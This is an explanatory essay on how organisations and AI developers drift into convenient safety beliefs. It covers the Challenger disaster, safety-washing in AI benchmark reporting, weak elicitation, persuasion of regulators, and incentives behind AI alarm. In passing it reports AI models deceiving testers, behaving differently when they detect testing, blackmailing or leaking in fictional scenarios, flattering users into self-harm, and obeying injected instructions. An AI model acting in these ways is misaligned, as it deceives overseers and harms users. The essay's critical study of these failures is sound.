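An organisation can drift into a convenient belief over several years, even if its staff follow the rules. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board, because hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident. His appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986), compared estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, and managers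 at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

Feynman offered two explanations for NASA managers' low estimate of the risk of shuttle failure. They may have wanted to assure the government that NASA was reliable, so that it would keep funding the agency. Or they may have sincerely believed the estimate, which would mean that they had hardly communicated with their own engineers. Both could be true on Kunda's account of motivated reasoning, since needing money would give managers a reason to find a low estimate convincing.

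The shuttle's record before the accident could not have justified the managers' confidence. If the true risk was 1 in 100, the chance of completing the first 24 flights without a loss was about 79% (0.99^24), so those flights were weak evidence about which group was right. When the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, about 1 in 68.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the people closest to the O-rings. She found that managers had mostly followed the rules, contrary to the usual story that they knowingly gambled with lives to keep to the schedule. Engineers first saw gas damage to an O-ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. The design did not allow for such damage, but they judged the risk acceptable because the shuttle had returned safely, the ring seemed to have some margin left, and there was a second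 ring behind it. When later flights came back with more damage, they compared it with what they had accepted before and extended the range of what they would accept. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance.

On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA officials challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled them. The commission later compared O-ring damage with temperature across every previous flight. It found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. Nobody presented this comparison that night, not even the engineers who wanted a delay. It would have supported their case, so their omission looks like an ordinary mistake. Some of what seems to be wishful thinking in an organisation may also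 be ordinary mistakes.

AI developers could come to treat warnings as normal in a similar way. The first time a model deceives its testers, the developer may stop work to investigate. If it then releases the model and nothing terrible happens, the next team can truthfully report that its model is no more deceptive than one already on sale. OpenAI's decision to resume testing before the Hugging Face break-in looks a little like this, but poor communication among its staff explains it at least as well.

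A developer that gets used to a small risk may accept it again with every model. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) discusses a suggestion by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that a 2% chance of extinction would be tolerable in exchange for continued AI development. Häggström warns that if developers instead accepted a 2% risk for each new model, humanity would probably not survive a few dozen releases.

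### Why denial can spread through a group

Vaughan's account doesn't require anyone to prefer ignorance, but in *Groupthink* (2013), the economist Roland Bénabou modelled why people might prefer it and why that preference could spread. The people in his model care about what will happen to them and also about how they feel while they wait. When they face bad news, they feel dread, more for larger losses. They feel better if they ignore the news, but they make worse decisions.

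A simplified version with invented numbers gives the main idea. Suppose that ten people work on a project and receive a serious warning. Anyone who ignores it keeps pushing the project forward, which eventually costs that person 3 units and each colleague 1 unit. The dread of a loss is half as bad as the loss itself. If *k* of her colleagues ignore the warning, a team member will lose *k* units because of them, whatever she does. Facing the truth adds *k*/2 in dread, while ignoring it adds 3 in bad decisions. She therefore does better to ignore the warning if

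*k*/2 > 3

which means that at least seven of her nine colleagues are ignoring it. If they all face it, she has nothing to dread, and she faces it too. If they all ignore it, facing it alone would cost her 4.5 in dread, so she joins them. The same ten people could end up in either position after the same warning, and nobody would gain by being the only one to change.

Denial spreads to an employee in this way only if other people's denial makes the outcome worse for her and she cannot escape it. If she could sell her shares and leave, her colleagues' mistakes would not hurt her, and she would have less reason to avoid the evidence. If their misplaced confidence helped her, for example by making them work harder on something that benefited her too, the truth would become easier to bear as more of them denied it. Bénabou also found that denial tends to spread down a hierarchy, because subordinates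 depend more on their boss's decisions than the boss does on theirs.

A global catastrophe from AI would meet both conditions unusually well. A safety researcher who fears one can resign, as Jacob Coxon did, but she cannot escape the consequences if her former employer goes ahead. If she also thinks nobody will listen, knowing more will only make her miserable, and concluding that the model is fine would be a relief. The same could happen between companies. A developer that expects all its rivals to press on has more reason to dread the truth than one that expects them to stop.

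Bénabou's model also suggests how denial could end. When Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, he may have made it easier for people at other companies to take the danger seriously, because they had less reason to think that everyone else would keep going anyway. But the Hugging Face incident is a simpler explanation for the change in attitude, and nobody has shown that the model describes AI developers. It also applies poorly to a researcher who could stop a dangerous release by speaking up, because knowing about the danger would be useful to her as well as painful.

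### How AI developers justify going ahead

The leaders of AI companies do not fit a simple picture of denial. Häggström asks why they keep building systems that might kill everyone, and he rules out ignorance of the risk. Altman has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", Amodei has put the risk at 10 to 25 percent, and both signed a public statement in 2023 about the danger of extinction. Häggström suggests four other explanations, and believes that all of them contribute:

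- If we do not build it, someone else will.
- It is better for humanity that we build superintelligence before our competitors do.
- We can handle it, and will solve alignment in time.
- The company and the market reward going ahead in the short term.

He admits that speculating about other people's psychology is "fraught and potentially uncharitable", and his evidence comes mostly from public statements and company histories. According to those histories, OpenAI's founders partly distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI.

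Häggström's list fits Kunda's account, though he does not make the connection himself. The first three explanations are arguments that might persuade a neutral observer, and the fourth is a motive for believing them. A chief executive can therefore accept that AI might cause extinction and still reach the convenient conclusion that stopping would achieve nothing, or that his own company is the safest one to do the work. Such a person will consider a model safe enough to release if the alternative looks worse. None of this shows that the arguments are wrong.

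Häggström also cites OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, released with the model in 2023, which concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and added that the risks needed further research. He compares this to a 1946 report on whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, which found it very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable". The comparison is imperfect, because the first atomic test had taken place the year before that report. Both conclusions appear to have been right, but in both cases the people in charge went ahead before the remaining doubts were resolved.

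### Motive or prior belief?

Much of this behaviour could have a more innocent explanation. As Kunda recounts, critics in the 1970s argued that people might reach flattering conclusions simply because their existing beliefs made those conclusions seem more plausible. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand made a modern version of this objection in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020). In many experiments, Democrats and Republicans read versions of the same study with different conclusions, and each group rates the study more highly when the conclusion suits its politics. But the two groups held different beliefs beforehand, and it is reasonable to be more suspicious of a result one has good reason to find surprising.

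The same thing could happen in an AI safety team. Suppose a test flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. A reviewer who initially saw a 1% chance that the model was dangerous should raise that to only about 7% after the test flags it, while one who started at 50% should go to about 89%. It is consistent for the first reviewer to suspect a fault in the test and ask for a repeat, and for the second to want the release cancelled, even if neither wants a particular result. If optimists are more likely to take jobs at AI companies, much as the tobacco industry may have hired scientists who already agreed with it, a company's whole safety team could look biased by money when nobody in it was.

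To separate the two explanations, a researcher has to change what people want without changing what they believed beforehand. Babcock's and Spamann's experiments come close because they assigned sides at random, so the two sides should have started with the same beliefs on average. That rules out prior belief as the cause of the gap, but it does not prove that a wish was the cause, because having a side also gives people a task. A student who has just prepared one side's arguments may find them convincing without caring who wins. Spamann notes that the bias persists after people give up their roles and no longer have a reason to distort their views, which he thinks fits better with people trying to keep their beliefs coherent.

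Another approach is to vary how much the conclusion matters to the reader. In a study by Kunda, men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, and men showed no such difference. Among the women, the difference appeared only when the article described the health risk as serious. Heavy coffee drinkers of both sexes probably had similar beliefs about coffee, so the women's personal stake is a more likely explanation than their prior beliefs. But Kunda could not randomly assign people to drink coffee, so the study is not conclusive.

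In *The Fake News Effect* (2024), the economist Michael Thaler asked people political questions with numerical answers, and had them give a figure they thought was as likely to be too high as too low. A source that either always told the truth or always lied then told them that the true answer was higher or lower than their figure. Since they thought both messages were equally likely to be true, the message gave them no evidence about whether the source was truthful. Yet they trusted the source more when the message suited their politics.

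Someone could run a similar experiment on AI safety. Volunteers would estimate how often a model deceives its testers, then receive a message that the true rate is higher or lower than their estimate. Half of them, chosen at random, would earn a bonus if another panel later approved the model, so they would want good news but couldn't influence the decision. If they trusted reassuring messages more than the other volunteers did, the bonus would be the cause. If both groups trusted the messages equally, companies would gain little by taking shares away from their safety staff, and would do better to hire some people who expect the model to be dangerous.

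## How can weak evidence be made to look like safety?

A developer that sincerely believes its model is safe still has to convince other people, usually with tests that it chose, ran and described itself. Even if every result is true, the report can make the model look safer than it is. This is one kind of safety-washing, a term that also covers presenting research or practices as more relevant to safety than they are.

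The word "safetywashing" comes from "greenwashing". The 2022 LessWrong post *Safetywashing* begins with a two-acre butterfly preserve in California owned by the oil company Chevron. Chevron spends little on the preserve and many millions on advertisements about it, according to the post. Its AI example is a new company that was training models to operate other software and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". One commenter remembered often hearing the term among people working on AI ethics in 2018, so the post probably spread the term rather than coined it.

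*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, applies the term to organisations that exaggerate how well their safety methods and tests work, or that advertise a more capable model as a safer one.

Safety-washing can happen without anyone lying, and the work behind it may do some good. According to the LessWrong post, hotel signs asking guests to reuse their towels probably help the environment slightly, and some of the people who put them up probably care about it. Readers can likewise conclude far too much from a useful safety test run by sincere people.

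### Safety scores that rise with ability

Researchers can measure how easily a developer could pass off a more capable model as a safer one. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, a paper that Hendrycks co-wrote, did this for dozens of safety benchmarks (standard tests that allow people to compare models). Their method had three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put all the scores on the same scale.
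2. They calculated the weighted combination of these tests on which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. It accounted for about 71% of the variation, because models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. Each model's total on this combination became its capability score.
3. They ranked the models by capability and again by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the reverse order.

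They arranged every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model. These are some of the results:

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Treating social groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
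| Resisting tricks that people wrote to defeat safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Behaving ethically in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not flattering the user's opinions | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

For comparison, the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82, so ETHICS correlated with general ability about as strongly as one maths exam does with another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. Hendrycks helped create both ETHICS and WMDP, so the results don't simply favour his own work.

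A developer that trains a larger model without doing any new safety work can expect better scores on the first three benchmarks. It could publish all three scores as progress on safety, although the new model would probably also flatter its users more and know more about biological weapons.

The choice of formula can have the same effect. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when its stated confidence is 70%. Suppose one model always gives 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, and another always gives 90% and is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score, where lower is better, averages the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). It gives the first model 0.24 and the second 0.09 because the second is right more often. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between language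 models' accuracy and their Brier scores, but 0.20 when they used a formula that measures only calibration error.

An improvement on a safety benchmark can be useful even if scores on that benchmark correlate highly with general capabilities. For example, users benefit if larger models repeat fewer misconceptions. But Ren and colleagues argue that such problems will probably shrink anyway as models improve, so safety researchers should work on the problems that won't. They also warn that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good.

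These results are dated, since the strongest models in the study are from early 2024. Later work suggests the pattern depends on the measure and the models. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on benchmarks for AI agents. In one benchmark, R-Judge, models judge whether an agent's recorded actions were unsafe. The models' average accuracy on safe and unsafe records rose with their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.71), but their accuracy on the safe records alone hardly did (0.16).

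Wang and colleagues also used fictional scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone or leak information. Among 21 models, the more knowledgeable ones behaved worse, with a correlation of −0.44. When they expanded the group to 40 models, the correlation weakened to −0.16, and they could not rule out that the difference was due to chance. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes early signs from several other benchmarks that more capable agents misbehave more or are easier to attack, but does not check those findings. A developer that wants to present a higher score as progress on safety would therefore have to measure the correlation again for its own models.

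### Choosing the test

A developer can also choose the benchmark on which its model looks best. Wang and colleagues compared 18 models on three agent benchmarks and got three different rankings. Meta's small model Llama-3.1-8B came first on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. It came second to last on InjecAgent, which measures whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can do well by being incompetent. Meta could still have truthfully advertised that its model came first.

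R-Judge's scoring rewards a different kind of failure. About 53% of its records are unsafe, so a program that always answered "unsafe" would catch all of them, and 53% of its warnings would be correct. R-Judge's main score, F1, combines these two figures as 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1), or 0.69. Five of the 21 real models scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent and the program could not.

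Easy tests hide differences between models. Bengio and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when many models score near the top and their scores no longer separate them. Something similar may have happened in April 2025, when OpenAI published a report on its model o3. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examines o3's results on a test of solving problems in virology laboratories. OpenAI had asked for the single correct answer to each question, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, later gave both models a much harder version that asked them to identify every correct answer. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that the easier version had not shown.

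There is no sign that OpenAI chose the easier format to hide this. SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report, and in that same report OpenAI had made another biology test harder and explained the change. OpenAI has since replaced some of its saturated safety tests, which a company that only wanted good scores would have kept. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it reported results on conversations it had selected because its existing models handled them badly.

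Even a developer that picks hard tests can only test for dangers it has thought of. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for known risks, using situations fixed in advance. Two looked for entirely unforeseen behaviour. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives an example of what such tests can miss. In April 2025, OpenAI's tests failed to detect that GPT-4o had become so eager to please that it encouraged some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm.

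### Trying too little

A test of dangerous abilities shows only what a model did under the conditions of the test. Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation, and it can require better instructions, extra tools or repeated attempts. If a model solves a hacking task 10% of the time, it will usually fail a test that allows one attempt. But a real hacker can try as often as they like, and with ten attempts the chance of at least one success is 65% (1 − 0.9^10).

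Zach Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, collected several cases in which elicitation changed the result:

- Other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, and on one set the model's score rose from 5% to 100%.
- Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts, and got about 0.72.
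- Anthropic measured its model Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 on a set of AI research tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had got 0.51 from the same model on the same tasks. Anthropic noted that the two figures were not directly comparable.

Stein-Perlman admits that he picked these examples because they were bad. He could not do a systematic study because the companies published too little. Meta was also right that its model did not have dangerous hacking abilities, but its tests had given no good reason to think so.

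Nearly all mistakes in such a test favour the developer. If the staff forget to give the model a tool, or the model formats its answer wrongly, it looks weaker and therefore safer. A developer can benefit from these mistakes without planning to, simply by examining good results less closely than bad ones, as people usually do. Bengio and colleagues point out that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and may then behave differently, which may add to the error.

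The leading companies seem to have improved. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) credited Anthropic with strong elicitation in its tests of autonomous research and scheming. They noted that the leading companies test versions of their models without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, so a refusal is no longer mistaken for inability. But they described xAI's elicitation as weak.

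### Leaving the pass mark undefined

If a developer doesn't say in advance which result would count as dangerous, it can call almost any result safe. When OpenAI released o3, it said its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. Stein-Perlman points out that o3 nearly reached the maximum on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI did not explain why these scores meant that o3 did not yet have this ability, or which scores would have shown that it did.

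Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice test results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and compared them only with those of its earlier models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other studies. Gemini had beaten the experts on three of the tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. This doesn't prove that Gemini was dangerous, because answering questions about a virus is much easier than making one. But the usual reason for ruling out danger is that a model knows less than an expert, and readers who saw only the original chart could not have known that this reason didn't apply to Gemini.

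Anthropic published thresholds for many of its tests, but mostly without explaining what they meant or which ones its decision depended on. With Claude Sonnet 3.7, it had also warned that one set of biology tests had become too easy to be used to rule out danger. It did not repeat that warning when it reported that its Claude 4 models were below the threshold on the same set.

Reed and colleagues checked whether the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stated what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion, and found that none did so adequately. They sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams and considered any disagreements before publishing. They grant that a developer can have good reasons to weigh all the evidence together instead of applying a fixed rule, because the science is young. The developer could still publish a list of worrying results in advance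 and revise it as it learns more.

No company replied in the comments under Stein-Perlman's post. One reader defended Anthropic's high thresholds, arguing that current tests don't require long memory or continuous learning, so a model can do well on them and still be little help in a real attack. That could be right, but then a low score on the same tests wouldn't be very reassuring either, because the tests measure the wrong thing.

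The companies soon changed their claims. By the end of August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities, and that safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This position was more cautious, but it made the safety claim depend on how well the safeguards worked, which is even harder for outsiders to check than test scores.

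A year later, in 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that developers' safety frameworks still rarely set numerical thresholds, so the public could seldom tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. The institute could not verify the companies' claims. Its own grading is also unclear in one place, where OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 is a C in the summary table and a C+ in the text.

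### Redefining the risk

Developers can also meet a standard by narrowing it. In May 2025, shortly before Anthropic first had to meet its stricter security standard against the theft of model weights, it changed the standard so that it no longer covered theft by some insiders, including many employees with access to the systems that handle the weights. The original standard may have been unrealistic, and Anthropic published the change. But a claim to meet the standard now meant less than it would have a month earlier, and few readers would have compared the two versions.

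Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticised an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" even at the leading companies, which did not explain how they had chosen their list of risks. One reviewer complained that Meta's framework "narrows what counts as in-scope risk". No company had run a trial with its flagship model to measure how much it helps people carry out a dangerous task, although such a trial is much closer to the danger than a multiple-choice test. The reviewers also raised the issue of safety-washing, because companies promote their products as safer than the alternatives when they differ only marginally on the largest risks.

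Many reassurances cover only the public release of a model. OpenAI disclosed that many of its staff had been using the model for some time before outside testers finished their work. A report on whether a model is safe to sell can be correct and still leave out this period of internal use. The Hugging Face attack happened inside the company, before any release.

A high pass rate can also be weaker evidence of safety than readers think. According to Yu and colleagues, 79% of safety benchmarks rely mainly on simple pass rates, which ignore how often a situation arises and how much harm it would do. They propose taking the share of harmful requests of a given kind that a model answers and multiplying it by that kind's share of all requests. In their data, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests related to self-harm and 84.8% of sexual ones. Sexual requests made up 5.93% of real conversations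 and requests about self-harm 0.05%, so the model would answer a harmful sexual request about 9 times in every 1,000 requests overall and one about self-harm about once in every 90,000. These figures still leave out severity, and one answer about self-harm could do more harm than hundreds of answers to sexual requests.

### Persuading a regulator with honest results

Suppose the law closed most of these routes and made developers publish every test and result. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, showed how much a person could still influence a decision just by designing the test. In their example, a prosecutor chooses how to investigate a defendant, and a judge who knows the prosecutor wants a conviction decides the case. The same analysis applies to a developer that designs a safety test and a regulator who decides whether to approve the model.

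Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 models are safe and 700 are unsafe, and that the regulator and the developer both know this. The regulator approves a model if the test result makes it at least 50% likely to be safe. The developer wants approval whether or not the model is safe, but it has to reveal how the test works and report the result honestly.

Without a test, each of the 1,000 models has a 30% chance of being safe, so the regulator rejects them all. With a perfect test, she approves the 300 safe ones. The developer can get more models approved with a test that passes every safe model and also three in seven of the unsafe ones, or 300 of the 700. A model that passes is then exactly 50% likely to be safe, and the regulator approves all 600 that pass, including the 300 unsafe ones.

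The regulator knows that the developer designed the test to win approvals and that half of the models she approves are unsafe. She approves them because they meet her standard, so she has not made a mistake, and nobody has falsified a result. But the test has helped only the developer, since she makes the right decision for 700 models (300 safe ones approved and 400 unsafe ones rejected), the same number as if she had ignored the test and rejected everything.

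The result depends heavily on her standard. If she requires a probability *t* that a model is safe, the developer wants as many models as possible to pass while keeping a share *t* of them safe. The 300 safe models always pass, so 300/*t* models pass in total.

| Confidence required | Models approved per 1,000 | Unsafe models approved | Share of unsafe models that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 600 | 300 | 43% |
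| 80% | 375 | 75 | 11% |
| 95% | 316 | 16 | 2.3% |
| 99% | 303 | 3 | 0.4% |

At 95%, the regulator approves about 32% of models, and 5% of those are unsafe. She still approves every safe model, because the developer responds to the stricter standard by designing a more accurate test. A strict standard therefore removes most of the reason to design a weak test, since the developer's gain over using a perfect test falls from 300 extra approvals to 16.

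This works only if an accurate test exists. In the earlier payoff example, serving the public's interest required 99.98% confidence. To reach that, a test could pass only about one in 12,000 unsafe models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful ability at all. A regulator who insisted on 99.98% confidence today would probably have to reject every model, including the safe ones.

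### Where practice differs

The persuasion model overstates how precisely a developer can exploit its choice of test. Real developers cannot design a test that passes exactly three in seven unsafe models, because nobody knows which models are unsafe. They can only use cruder methods, such as choosing an easier format or allowing fewer attempts. They also don't know how likely a model is to be safe before the test. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor with a similar problem, who knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. If earlier prosecutors had all designed their investigations to win as many convictions as possible, half of those convicted and none of those acquitted would be guilty, so only 20% of defendants would be guilty. An AI developer knows even less, because there is no long record of verdicts on earlier models.

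In another respect, Kamenica and Gentzkow's model is too optimistic. It assumes that the prosecutor must report whatever he finds, but an AI developer can run a test and keep the result to itself. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, asks developers whether they ran unreported tests on earlier versions of a model and how they deal with this "file-drawer" risk.

The model also assumes that the regulator knows how the test works. Suppose she believes that it passes 1% of unsafe models when it passes 43%. She will approve the same 600 models, but expect about 14 of them to be unsafe when 300 are. In this case she has been misled, and a missing paragraph about elicitation could be the cause.

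Finally, in most countries a developer can release an AI model without anyone's approval. In the persuasion model, this is equivalent to a regulator who approves by default. An informative test can then only make approval less likely, so the developer does best to run none. This may partly explain why the Future of Life Institute found little or nothing to assess in the risk testing of DeepSeek, Mistral and some other companies. It doesn't explain why Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish long reports that include unflattering results. They might have reasons that the persuasion model leaves out, such as fear of an accident, the wish to be trusted, and wanting to know whether their models are dangerous.

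## Who gains from saying that the danger continues?

Developers, safety organisations, regulators and the media can all gain from continued alarm, usually long before anyone can know whether it was justified. Some of the developers that publish unflattering test results also warn the public of catastrophe. Anyone who distrusts an all-clear because the speaker gains from it should be just as suspicious of a warning for the same reason.

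### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle, then at the US Federal Trade Commission, explained how campaigners and profiteers can end up supporting the same rule without having to meet. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the American South. Baptists supported it because they thought selling alcohol on the Sabbath was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, liked it because it closed their legal competitors one day a week. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, and the bootleggers could quietly reward the politicians for it.

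The Baptists in Yandle's account may or may not be right. Sulphur from coal smoke harms people, and in the late 1970s American environmental groups wanted less of it. The resulting rules effectively made new power stations install scrubbers, which clean the smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal from the West. That suited the producers of dirtier eastern coal, because power companies had less reason to buy the cleaner kind. These producers were the bootleggers, and their interest affected how the rules reduced sulphur, but the sulphur was still harmful.

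For AI, the bootlegger would be an established developer that can afford to comply with rules its rivals cannot. Suppose compulsory audits cost $20 million a year. A developer with $40 billion in sales would spend 0.05% of its revenue on them, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half. A rule that covered only the largest models would remove most of this advantage, so the details of a developer's proposal are better evidence of its motives than its support for regulation.

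People who accuse companies of exaggerating the danger can also have commercial interests. In *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?*, the journalist Ken Klippenstein (2026) recalls that in 2023 the AI scientists Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng accused large companies of spreading fear to protect themselves from competition. Both men champion open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A law requiring a licence to release a powerful model would most affect developers that give their models away. Klippenstein thinks LeCun and Ng may well be right about the motive, but he calls the dispute a fight between two business models.

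Not every large developer gains from alarm. Meta planned to spend $65 million on politics in 2026 and has created four political action committees to fight state regulation of AI, according to the technology newsletter Platformer.

A safety organisation has less money at stake than a developer, but its existence may depend on the danger, since many of these organisations would have to close or find another purpose if donors believed the danger had passed. This need not make them dishonest. The American charity now called the March of Dimes began in 1938 as a campaign against polio and paid for the development of a vaccine. After the vaccine succeeded in 1955, the charity announced this and turned to birth defects. But most charities' success is harder to measure than a fall in polio cases.

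Companies that sell safety services also benefit when people worry about AI. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda written under RAND's rules on conflicts of interest, recommends more auditing and security testing of AI companies. Three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells both. The agenda discloses this and acknowledges that its recommendations could expand Irregular's market. The recommendations may still be good, since people who test AI systems for a living know more than most people about what the tests miss.

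A regulator that declares a danger over may lose staff and powers, and its officials will take the blame if the danger returns. Journalists gain readers from frightening stories. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (Bode, 2026), Karl Bode complains that the press's obsession with doomsday hides the collapse of ordinary regulation, and Klippenstein captions a picture of the coverage "Get those clicks!" Scepticism also has a paying audience, and both men open their own articles by asking readers to subscribe.

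### Emergencies that outlast their cause

American presidents gain special powers when they declare a national emergency, and they have often been slow to give them up. In 1973 a Senate committee reported that four emergencies were still in force. The oldest was Franklin Roosevelt's, from the banking crisis of 1933. The others dated from the Korean War, a postal strike in 1970 and a currency crisis in 1971. Together they gave the president access to about 470 provisions of law.

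Congress responded in 1976 with the National Emergencies Act, under which an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency in November 1979, ten days after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran. The hostages came home in January 1981, but presidents of both parties went on renewing the emergency for more than four decades. The Act also required Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, which it almost never did.

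Presidents justified the renewals by pointing out that relations with Iran had not returned to normal and that work on the agreements that freed the hostages was unfinished. The powers had also become useful for other purposes, especially sanctions. Presidents have ended dozens of other emergencies, so the Iranian case shows only that an emergency can persist in this way.

It also shows that a government can offer reassurance and still maintain that there is a danger. The US government could celebrate the hostages' return and keep the powers that their capture had justified. If AI ever leads to emergency powers, an official could announce that the danger has passed and still find reasons to keep the powers.

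### The dispute of autumn 2026

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI warned that their own most advanced models were dangerous, and called for regulation and independent testing before release. President Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China. In an Associated Press story published by ABC News as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), Garance Burke asked what the companies had to gain, and suggested that the answer might involve the coming midterm elections and the money the companies and their investors could make by listing their shares. Analysts and former government evaluators told her that the companies seemed to want public favour and a chance to set their own safety rules.

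Critics have made three main versions of this charge:

- **The warnings advertise the product.** Michael Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning of extinction also promotes the technology's extraordinary power.
- **They distract from present harms.** Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told Burke that talk of existential risk pushes aside dangers that exist today, such as military AI systems that already kill people. Natasha Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, adds data centres to the list.
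- **They keep competitors out.** In a version of Burke's story in Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (2026), the PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes predicts that the largest companies will build "a wall or a moat" and give safety as the reason.

The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow (2026), in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, explains why AI companies might want protection from competition. Customers can easily switch chatbots, so a developer that spends billions on a better model may lose them as soon as a rival improves on it. The companies could agree not to compete, but such a pact would break antitrust law and leave the market open to Chinese open-weight models, which Doctorow estimates are only four months behind. A government that feared superintelligence might permit the pact and keep the Chinese models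 out.

The White House also had interests beyond economic growth. Burke notes that Trump had struck deals tying the economy more closely to Silicon Valley's success, and that Trump's adviser David Sacks, who blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for calls to slow down, is a venture capitalist.

In *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, Michael Lind (2026) writes that Lina Khan, who fought large technology companies as head of the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, agreed with Trump that existing laws were adequate. That would make her a more credible supporter of the president's position, since she has no obvious reason to flatter the industry. But the post Lind quotes says only that AI companies are not exempt from existing law, and it calls for enforcing that law alongside "any new efforts", which is quite different from Trump's promise not to hinder the industry.

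### Were the warnings a corporate plot?

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, gives three reasons to reject the charge against the companies.

Alexander begins with experts who do not work for AI companies. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, now campaign about the danger. Alexander notes that LeCun, who is not worried, runs a $3 billion AI company.

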